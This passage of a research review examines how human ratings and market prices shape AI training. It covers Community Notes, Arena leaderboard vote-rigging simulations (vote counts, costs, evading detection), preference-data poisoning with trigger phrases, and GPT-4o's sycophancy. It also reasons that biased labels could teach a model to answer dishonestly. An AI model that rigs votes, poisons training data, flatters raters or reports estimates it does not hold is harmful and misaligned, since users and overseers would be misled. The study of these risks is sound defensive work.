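*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that raters responded to this incentive. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis of disagreement fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's viewpoint and their ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

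The correlation would also have fallen if raters had become fairer, and X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. The best evidence for conformity is that raters who had experienced the change went on to shift more than newcomers did, though the difference was small. Raters from the smaller side also moved away from controversial subjects. The share of their ratings given to notes on those subjects fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

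The share of posts whose first note eventually earned "helpful" status rose from 6.2% to 19.9% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial ones. An AI developer who trained on displayed notes would therefore have gained fewer examples on the subjects where people most disagree about the facts.

### Why displayed notes disappear

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) tracked notes after X displayed them. Their dataset covers 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings, up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes (10%), and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared from public view. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear, and notes on science and economics posts were less likely to.

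Displaying a note set off a burst of ratings. The researchers compared the four hours before display with the four hours after, and sorted raters by how often they had agreed with the note's writer. Net approval in the table is "helpful" ratings minus "not helpful" ratings in each 15-minute period.

| Immediate change when X displayed the note | Notes that stayed up | Notes that later disappeared |
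|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +17% | +90% |
| Net approval from raters who usually agree with the writer | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Net approval from raters in between | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| Net approval from raters who usually disagree with the writer | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The notes that disappeared gained more approval overall than those that stayed up, but the bridging rule lets opposition from the other side outweigh that support.

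One explanation is that raters were correcting mistakes. A newly displayed note gets more scrutiny, and someone who knows the subject may notice an error that the first raters missed. Another is that partisans marked down notes that embarrassed their side. Displaying a note brings it to the attention of the post author's followers, so opposition should grow even if nobody organises it. A third is that a group agreed to vote down particular notes.

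Chance must also account for some of the losses. A note's score is an estimate, and some notes pass the threshold only because their first few ratings were unusually favourable. Later ratings will tend to lower these notes' scores, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Chuai and colleagues think polarised or strategic rating explains why notes disappear better than poor note quality does. They reran the scoring rule without the ratings that opposing raters gave after the notes were displayed, and scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. But removing critical ratings should usually raise a note's score, whether or not the criticism was right. Opposing raters also turned against notes citing high-quality websites, which is stronger evidence because raters who were correcting poor notes should mostly have marked down badly sourced ones. Still, a note can cite a good source and misread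 the post.

Expert checks would help to separate these explanations. Professional fact-checkers could assess a random sample of displayed notes without knowing which had disappeared. If notes disappeared because raters were correcting mistakes, the missing notes should contain more errors than the others. Raters in the middle should also have turned against the missing notes, but their net approval of those notes rose. If notes disappeared because of a partisan reaction, opponents, each acting independently, should have marked down accurate and inaccurate notes alike.

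Coordination should leave a different pattern, with the same accounts rating the same notes within a short time of each other more often than their politics and interests would predict. Researchers can look for this in the public data, but even a strong match would not be conclusive, because people who follow the same politician see the same posts at the same time. Private messages or records of payments would be better evidence, but the public data doesn't include them.

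### Organised rating remains an allegation

Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, but people can share a political motive without organising. Selvam and colleagues devised an attack that shows how a coordinated group could fabricate agreement. Chuai and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. None of these studies identifies an organised group that changed a real note's status.

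A skilful campaign to suppress notes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary partisan disagreement, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Journalists could compare UMA voters' decisions with their bets because both were recorded on public blockchains. Community Notes raters have no visible stake in the result, and the public data do not name them.

### Accuracy, coverage and silence

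Expert evidence on the accuracy of notes is limited. Allen, Martel and Rand had professional fact-checkers examine 57 posts that Birdwatch participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. This test is lenient, and it measures how well participants chose posts rather than whether their notes were accurate. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that the rule selects accurate notes. Vaccines have many authoritative sources, so the finding may not extend to a disputed report from a war zone.

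Community Notes also depends partly on professional fact-checkers, whom it is often said to replace. Nudo and colleagues cite research showing that note writers frequently draw on fact-checks. Direct links are less common. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 0.7% of the human-written notes in their sample cited the fact-checking site Snopes, while 18.7% cited X itself. Counting links understates the dependence, though, because a note may cite a news story that relied on a fact-check.

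The few notes that X publishes also take a long time to appear. The delay averaged 26 hours for notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, according to figures that Truong and colleagues collected. The share of proposed notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Meta reported publishing about 6%. Truong and colleagues also cite a study of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note, which found that users never saw the note in 74% of cases.

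The absence of a note is poor evidence that a post is true. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are misleading, that volunteers write an accurate note for each of them, and that X displays no notes on the other 800. If 74% of the accurate notes never appear, 148 of the 948 posts without a note are misleading. That is 16%, compared with 20% of all posts. A developer who labelled every post without a note "true" would train the model on 148 misleading posts labelled as true. The real figure could be higher, because many misleading posts never get an accurate note.

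The gaps in coverage are also larger for politics. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed seven months of data and found that X displayed 8.9% of human-written notes overall but only 5.7% of those on politics. The label "needs more ratings" covers both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes with dozens of ratings whose support came mostly from one side, so a developer who read it literally would mistake a political dispute for a lack of attention.

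### Notes written by AI

X began letting outside developers' AI systems propose notes in 2025, though people still rate the notes. In February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. The table compares three studies' figures for how often X displayed each kind of note.

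| Study | Posts covered | AI-written notes displayed | Human-written notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street, September 2025–March 2026 | All posts with notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025–January 2026 | Only posts that their AI wrote about | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues, February–May 2026 | All posts with notes | 14.1% (Collaborative Notes: 1.8%) | 9.0% |

R Street, a think tank that uses its findings to argue against regulation, concludes that AI notes outperform human ones. Its data cover 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. But AI writers can only write about posts that enough users have already flagged. In Li and Bakker's trial, which compared notes on the same posts, X displayed human notes twice as often as in R Street's full dataset. Much of the AI writers' apparent advantage may therefore come from which posts they write about.

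Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. When a post had both kinds, the human note came first 66% of the time. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring rule holds back notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human notes.

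Individual raters favoured the AI's notes. On average, left-leaning raters marked them helpful 80% of the time, compared with 68% for human notes. Raters in the middle did so 90% and 77% of the time, and those on the right 73% and 67%. The gap was smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post. They gave both notes the same rating in 71% of those comparisons, and rated the AI's note higher in 54% of the rest. Li and Bakker were testing their own system, and both had helped write the proposal to train AI note writers on ratings, but they published their code.

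Collaborative Notes did much worse, at least partly because few people rated them. The median note had five raters across all its versions. The people who rated them were more politically polarised than other raters and had cast nearly four times as many ratings on average.

### Writing for the raters

The AI notes in these studies were tailored to raters' preferences to varying degrees, but all three studies measured success by whether raters approved the notes or the notes passed X's rule, not by expert checks of accuracy. Raters liked the AI notes' directness and sources. In R Street's data, raters who rejected an AI note were less likely to call it biased or speculative than raters who rejected a human note. These findings don't rule out the neutral-sounding but false notes that Li and colleagues warned about.

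Collaborative Notes offer the closest look at a deployed model, Grok, adjusting its text to raters' wishes. De and colleagues found that 49% of raters' suggestions contained no link or checkable claim. Grok adopted 1.2% of the suggestions that only expressed a value judgement and 38% of those that criticised a source. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, but across 285 revisions, checkable suggestions did not produce clearly larger gains than uncheckable ones.

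The higher scores may also overstate the improvement. X replaces a draft more readily after raters reject it, and an unusually low score would tend to rise on the next attempt anyway. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the two versions were rated by largely different people.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. It appeared in 51% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. R Street reports that one developer improved a note-writing bot by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. In cases like these, satisfying raters makes a model more useful.

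A model rewarded for getting notes displayed could learn to avoid difficult subjects. In R Street's data, X displayed 22% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment, 16% of those on politics and 13% of those on war. The model could get a larger share of its notes displayed by writing more about celebrities and less about war, without becoming more accurate. Its notes would also feed into later training data. AI accounts wrote 13.9% of the notes displayed in the seven months the data covers, and X has not said who operates those accounts.

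Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding AI writers for notes with a new style or a different line of research. That might make the notes less uniform, but it wouldn't encourage a model to write about subjects where raters seldom agree.

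## Simulated vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards also depend on people's ratings of AI-written text. Unlike the bridging rule behind Community Notes, they don't discount votes that a shared viewpoint explains. The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers have raised models' rankings by adding false votes to copies of its data. Nobody has confirmed such an attack on the live site, where defences would make it more expensive. Developers can also gain an advantage within the rules by privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

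### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names are hidden. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that people prefer the first is

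1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A program calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. If two models have been compared only with each other and the first won 64 of 100 votes, its score is 100 points higher.

Gaps at the top are much smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in the first week of September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1,507 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505. By the formula, people should prefer the leader's answer to the runner-up's 50.3% of the time. The top ten were within 15 points of each other, so people should prefer the first model's answer to the tenth's only about 52% of the time. The top two scores had margins of error of four or five points, so the votes could not show which model was ahead.

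### Preference and factual accuracy

Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, and few are likely to check the facts first. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer invented a detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. If Surge's judgements were all correct, the voters did about as well as chance. But Surge has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, and people can disagree about which answer is better without either being false. The 52% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that votes track accuracy closely, but it is a poor estimate of how often voters choose the less accurate answer.

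Meta supplied a clearer example in April 2025, when it entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge, when someone asked it the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering.

Arena tries to separate substance from presentation with "style control". It adds terms to the scoring formula to estimate how much features such as length sway voters, then removes that effect. This can reduce the reward for padding, but it doesn't check facts, so a short, plainly written falsehood can still win.

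### How many false votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated a manipulator using a copy of Arena's records of 1.67 million votes. Arena hides the models' names to prevent favouritism, but models differ in how they word their answers, and a simple program recognised a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The simulated manipulator voted for that model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise did not vote.

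| Change in rank | False votes | Requests the manipulator had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's headline figure of about a thousand votes therefore leaves out most of the effort needed to rig the ranking. With 129 models in the simulation, the chosen model appeared in only about one pair in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that a manipulator can raise a model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. Suppose model A has only been compared with model B, and its record puts it 100 points ahead. If B then gains 20 points by beating other models, A also gains 20 without receiving any new votes, because its wins over B now count as wins over a stronger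 model. On the real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, so any one vote has a much smaller indirect effect, but the effects of thousands of votes add up.

Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes. They say in their abstract that "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's rank, but in their main test they used 20,000 to raise a model about ten places, or 2,000 votes per place. Voting only on the chosen model's pairs raised it about four places for the same effort. The reduction in effort is larger than a comparison of "hundreds" with "a thousand" suggests, because Min and colleagues count every pair the manipulator sees, while Huang and colleagues count only the pairs on which the manipulator voted.

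The main test also assumed that the manipulator always knew which models were answering. When the manipulator could not recognise half the pairs, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. However, the model in these follow-up tests started 92nd of 129, and Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed only about 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places. Min and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about the contest for first place.

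The number of false votes needed to change a leaderboard's rankings grows in proportion to its total votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated vote rigging on a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise many models by two or three places, and 10,000 could raise some by 15 to 20. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same percentages would be about 100,000 and 500,000 votes. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the study's dataset.

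Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were among the easiest to move, and September's top ten was such a cluster. Opus had about 72,000 votes and trailed by two points. If its usual opponents were about as strong as it was, roughly 400 extra wins would have closed the gap. This estimate ignores Arena's adjustments for style and for how often each model appears. With about 300 models on the site and random pairing, a manipulator who voted only on Opus's pairs would have needed about 60,000 requests to add those wins. The real number would probably be lower, because Arena may show leading models more often.

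A manipulator may be able to raise a model's rank without voting dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated people who always chose the answer they preferred but made only the kind of request that suited one model. This raised models by up to 15 places. A filter for false votes would miss it, because each vote is sincere and only the mix of requests is skewed. The researchers suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight.

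### What defences do to the price

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost $440 if the site had no defences, with nearly all of the money spent on training the program that recognises the model. Arena has always had some protection, so this estimate never applied to the real site. They divide the total cost into the costs of the recognition program, the accounts, and each request or vote. Defences mainly raise the last two.

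The table applies their approach to the 45,000 requests needed to move a model from second to first. The $440 and the $2.20 come from the paper. The $3 price of an account is an assumption based on the monthly price of a phone number in Selvam and colleagues' study of Community Notes. The limits per account are also illustrative.

| Defence | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| Accounts at $3, each good for 100 requests | $1,790 |
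| Accounts at $3, each good for 10 requests | $13,940 |
| Every request must be new, at $2.20 each | $99,000 |

The last figure applies only if the manipulator has to train a new recognition program for every request. That may be unnecessary, because Min and colleagues' program also recognised models from answers to questions it had not seen before. In a small check with real answers from Arena, it correctly identified each of three models in 22 to 30 of 30 attempts. A developer promoting its own model would also recognise it more easily than an outsider would. Requiring new requests could therefore add much less than $99,000 to the cost.

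Arena can also look for suspicious voting. Huang and colleagues compared each simulated user's votes with normal preferences. This exposed manipulators who voted at random on pairs without their chosen model, but those who followed the public ranking on these pairs avoided detection. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would help to catch the second group, but would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The manipulator's chosen model still rose six or seven places, and the rule would also discard honest votes for underdogs.

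When the Huang paper appeared, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and another test to screen out bots. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena said this was meant to remove arbitrary votes, but it might also catch clumsy manipulators. In January 2026, Arena began applying its other filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and rankings changed little.

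These offline simulations show how far the ranking moves once false votes count, but not how many false votes would get through on the live site. If Arena's filters removed nine in ten, a manipulator would need to cast ten times as many, and the extra activity might attract attention. The researchers had good reason not to run a live test, since it would have corrupted a ranking that other people rely on. Huang and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop a manipulator rich enough to hire many people who otherwise vote normally.

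### Testing many versions in private

Developers can seek an advantage without false votes or fake accounts. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately and decide which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. It also argues that a few favoured companies had much more access to testing and data than others. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

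Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and each receives 3,000 votes. Chance would typically move each copy's score by about six points, so the luckiest would score about 12 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the advantage is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes arrive. It objected that the study's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena also said that all developers may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

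The reply is persuasive about luck, because fresh votes on the released model correct a lucky start. But until they do, the extra 11 points matter, since in September 2026 they would have lifted the eighth-placed model level with the second. Fresh votes also can't correct for a version that the developer chose because it suits voters' tastes. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit of the system. That is true if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, but a developer could use the same process to select a model that pleases people more while getting more facts wrong.

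Arena has since changed some of its rules, but its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions. If a model was tested anonymously before release, its score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that gets an early score must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode if Arena notices the difference.

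According to The Decoder, the study called for the results of every tested version to stay visible and for a limit on how many versions a developer could submit at once. Arena's current rules include neither measure, but Arena does keep a public list of retired models, which the study also recommended.

### Money and unconfirmed claims in late 2026

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation, and that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million in June. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from companies that it ranks. But it also has a strong reason to protect the ranking's reputation, because a proven case of rigging would make those evaluations less valuable.

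Arena's newer leaderboards rely less on votes. One, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out longer tasks, using evidence such as whether people download the resulting files or have to try again. In October Arena added an "Alignment Index", which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is finished. These measures are closer to truthfulness than preference votes, but the main text leaderboard still depends on votes.

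People outside the AI companies can also profit from a change in rank. Mousterou (2025) describes a Polymarket bet, settled by Arena's leaderboard, on which company would have the top AI model at the end of January 2025. Someone who had bet on the second-placed company could have made money by rigging the ranking, even if nobody was fooled about which model was better.

One anonymous forum user claimed to have done this and made more than $10,000. Arena's team replied that such an attack would fail, and the claim remains unconfirmed. In the Huang paper, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, and Fleisig and colleagues cite no confirmed case in their study of November 2026. Outsiders can check Arena's arithmetic because it publishes its scoring code and a fraction of its votes, but they would struggle to detect manipulation, because identifying one person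 behind many accounts usually requires login and network records that a platform has good privacy reasons to withhold.

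## Training experiments with corrupted feedback

False votes change a leaderboard directly, but they change a model only if a developer trains on them. They have to be in the data when the developer collects it, remain after filtering and carry some weight in the reward. What the model learns from them then has to carry over to the questions people ask. In experiments with small models, a few hundred false ratings were enough to change answers on one subject, while scores on general tests hardly changed.

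### What a model learns from a distorted price

Suppose a developer trains a model to get a low Brier score against two labels, the market price and the eventual outcome. Let *q* be the true chance of the event, *m* the price, and *w* the share of the weight that goes to the price. If the model forecasts *p*, its expected penalty is

*w*(*p* − *m*)² + (1 − *w*)[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²].

The part in square brackets equals (*p* − *q*)² plus *q*(1 − *q*), and the forecast has no effect on that last term. The penalty is therefore smallest at

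*p* = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*q*,

which is the weighted average of the price and the true chance. If the true chance is 0.50 and someone has pushed the price to 0.60, a model trained only on prices learns to answer 0.60, bias included. With equal weight on price and outcome it learns 0.55, and with outcomes alone it learns 0.50.

Lee and colleagues suggest a mixture of this kind: a reward based on the outcome, with a penalty for straying from the market price. Danny Halawi and colleagues' scheme gives less protection against manipulation. It accepts forecasts up to 15 points from the price in the direction of the outcome, so only a forecast equal to the price counts as correct whichever way the question resolves. The safest answer is therefore the market price, even when it has been manipulated.

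The formula applies to groups of questions that the model can't tell apart. If a manipulator raises the price by ten points on one in ten similar questions, the average price is one point too high, and a model trained on prices learns roughly that one-point error. But if the manipulator instead targets every question about one company, the model can associate the higher prices with the company's name and learn the full ten-point error for that company alone.

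Testing the model against outcomes would expose the error only slowly. When the true chance is 50%, forecasting 60% worsens the Brier score by an average of 0.01. On any single question, though, the score is either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse than a 50% forecast would get. A developer would need about 400 independent, settled questions about that company to distinguish the bias from bad luck.

### Why a benchmark average moves less

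The same ten-point push has a much smaller effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark scores forecasts against market prices, as ForecastBench once did for open questions, and a manipulator shifts 25 of its 250 labels from 0.50 to 0.60. A forecaster who answers 0.50 loses 0.01 on each of those 25 questions, or 0.001 on average across the benchmark.

Forecasters who already disagreed with the market are affected more. One who answered 0.30 on the 25 questions would lose 0.005 on average, and one who answered 0.70 would gain 0.003. Differences of this size could decide a close contest, but they are less than half of the 0.0173 by which the superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench. A manipulator could therefore change a model's answer about one company more easily than a broad score, and the broad score is unlikely to reveal that the answer has changed.

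### Forecasters trained on prices or outcomes

Prices are less noisy than single outcomes, and there are more of them. Xu and colleagues point out that a market supplies a series of prices before the outcome is known, whereas the outcome alone shows little about which step of the model's research helped.

Levy, who trained models on Polymarket prices, also tried training on outcomes. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to the randomness of single outcomes.

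Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had more success. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the outcomes of 10,000 Polymarket questions, using a Brier penalty as the training signal. A larger run added 100,000 machine-generated questions. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

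| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained on outcomes, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Outcome training can work, but the market still scored much better than the trained model. If every Polymarket price had been ten points too high, and prices were otherwise well calibrated, the market's score would have been about 0.161, still better than the model's. A developer who cares only about average accuracy could reasonably train on a moderately biased market, but the harm would fall on people who ask about the manipulated subject.

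Turtel and colleagues also found that a training method can distort forecasts even when the labels are right. The standard version of their method generates several answers to a question and adjusts each reward for how much rewards vary across those answers. This weakened the penalty for rare, confident mistakes. The resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the adjustment, the share was 7.9%. An auditor therefore can't assume that an overconfident forecaster was trained on tampered labels.

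It is also unclear how closely Levy's models copied the market. The versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at roughly the same score, between −0.48 and −0.3. Levy thinks the short news summaries they worked from limited them. The measure may be part of the reason, because the best possible score falls as the price nears 50%. A model that exactly matched a price of 50% would score −0.69 on that question, and a perfect 0 is possible only when the price is 0% or 100%.

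Those summaries could mislead a model much more than a slightly biased price could. In one case, the summary wrongly concluded that a market on an Israel–Iran ceasefire would have settled as "yes". The model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. None of these forecasting experiments used a deliberately manipulated price, so the effect of pushing a price from 50% to 60% is still only a calculation.

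### False ratings aimed at single claims

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate manipulation through user ratings. The researchers simulated a single chatbot user who could write requests and rate the answers, but could not edit the answers or access the training system. The user approved answers that contained a chosen falsehood and disapproved of those that didn't. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They also checked their findings on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size.

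In the main runs, 200 of the 2,000 training items were planted false ratings, known as poisoned data. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer from two options.

| What the attacker promoted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal is real | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code with a security flaw | – | 53% |

Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, barely changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have concluded that the update was harmless.

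The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. This fits the price formula, in which only labels on similar questions matter.

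The results were weaker when the model had to write its own answer. It usually went back to its earlier answers about the made-up animal and the financial news, even in runs with 2,000 false ratings among 5,000 items. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

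The training method also made a large difference. The main results came from KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model chose the false claim about the animal only 11% of the time, and the claim appeared in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 51–65% with KTO. The DPO result still shows that the weakness isn't unique to KTO.

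### Changing general behaviour takes more

Earlier experiments suggest that changing a model's general behaviour takes far more false data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first posted in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues reversed some of the preferences in a set of 42,537 comparisons to make 7-billion-parameter models harmful. Reversing 0.5% of them, or about 212, was enough if the harm only had to appear when a request contained a secret trigger phrase and the attacker used inside access to a trained model to pick the most influential comparisons. Without a trigger, the attacker had to reverse about 25% of the comparisons, or 50% if they were picked at random.

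A partisan crowd or a group of hostile raters has no trigger phrase, so the 25% and 50% figures are a closer guide to what it would need to change a model's behaviour on every subject. Hillel and colleagues' attacker succeeded with less by targeting one claim at a time.

In *PoisonBench*, first posted in October 2024, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also used trigger phrases, testing 22 models of that period. When 3% of the preference data favoured answers that mentioned a particular name, such as Tesla or Trump, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one to 82 percentage points across the models.

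They conclude that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but their own equations suggest that the effect would be small for some targets. For Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four, but from a very low base. By their equation for this case, 1% of poisoned data would put Tesla in only about 0.25% of answers, and 3% in about 4.5%.

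Fu and colleagues also reversed preferences in 5% of the data to try to damage general qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Helpfulness was much easier to damage than truthfulness. When the trigger was present, Llama-3-8B's scores fell by 48 points for helpfulness, 15 for truthfulness and 7 for honesty. Another AI model assigned these scores after reading only the answers, so the honesty score can't measure whether an answer matched the tested model's own estimate.

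### How far a false fact spreads

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question might not use the falsehood elsewhere. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The training data were documents rather than ratings, with 1,000 false statements for each fact. They then asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers.

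In direct comparisons, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements. But training on false statements also caused other mistakes. Gemma-2-9B's answers led to the right capital on 88.1% of boards after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, and most of the extra wrong answers led to cities that the false statements had not promoted.

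Most of the damage again did not show up on general tests. Another model scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false statements about capitals. But training on true statements in the same format lowered the score almost as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily be due to chance.

Correcting the fact did not always undo the damage from false training. In one set of three runs, models further trained on true statements again chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But they picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models given the same correction without earlier false training did so in 88.4%. This result may be unusual, because most of the damage disappeared in a related experiment where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

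Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. A claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183.

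In a further test, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases "arrests for arson" still produced false claims of arson arrests in 58% of answers. Removing every false number from a training set, such as one built from Community Notes, could therefore leave the misleading wording in place.

### User approval without an attacker

The clearest case from a deployed system involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". The model also encouraged impulsive actions and fed users' anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

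OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the price formula, this would be like increasing the weight on the biased label.

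OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. The user trial had the same weakness as the training, because both depended on what users liked.

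OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and memories of past conversations, and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can reward the wrong behaviour without the model failing the developer's checks, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

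### When training damages honesty too

False labels can make a model mistaken if they change its internal estimate, or dishonest if they change only its answers. Suppose a manipulated market price of 60% is the model's only evidence about an event at a company. The model may then learn 60% as its real estimate, so its forecast is wrong but honest. If it has other evidence that prices for that company are ten points too high, it earns the most reward by still estimating 50% but answering 60%. A capable model is more likely to have that evidence, so it could learn dishonesty from the same labels that would only mislead a weaker model.

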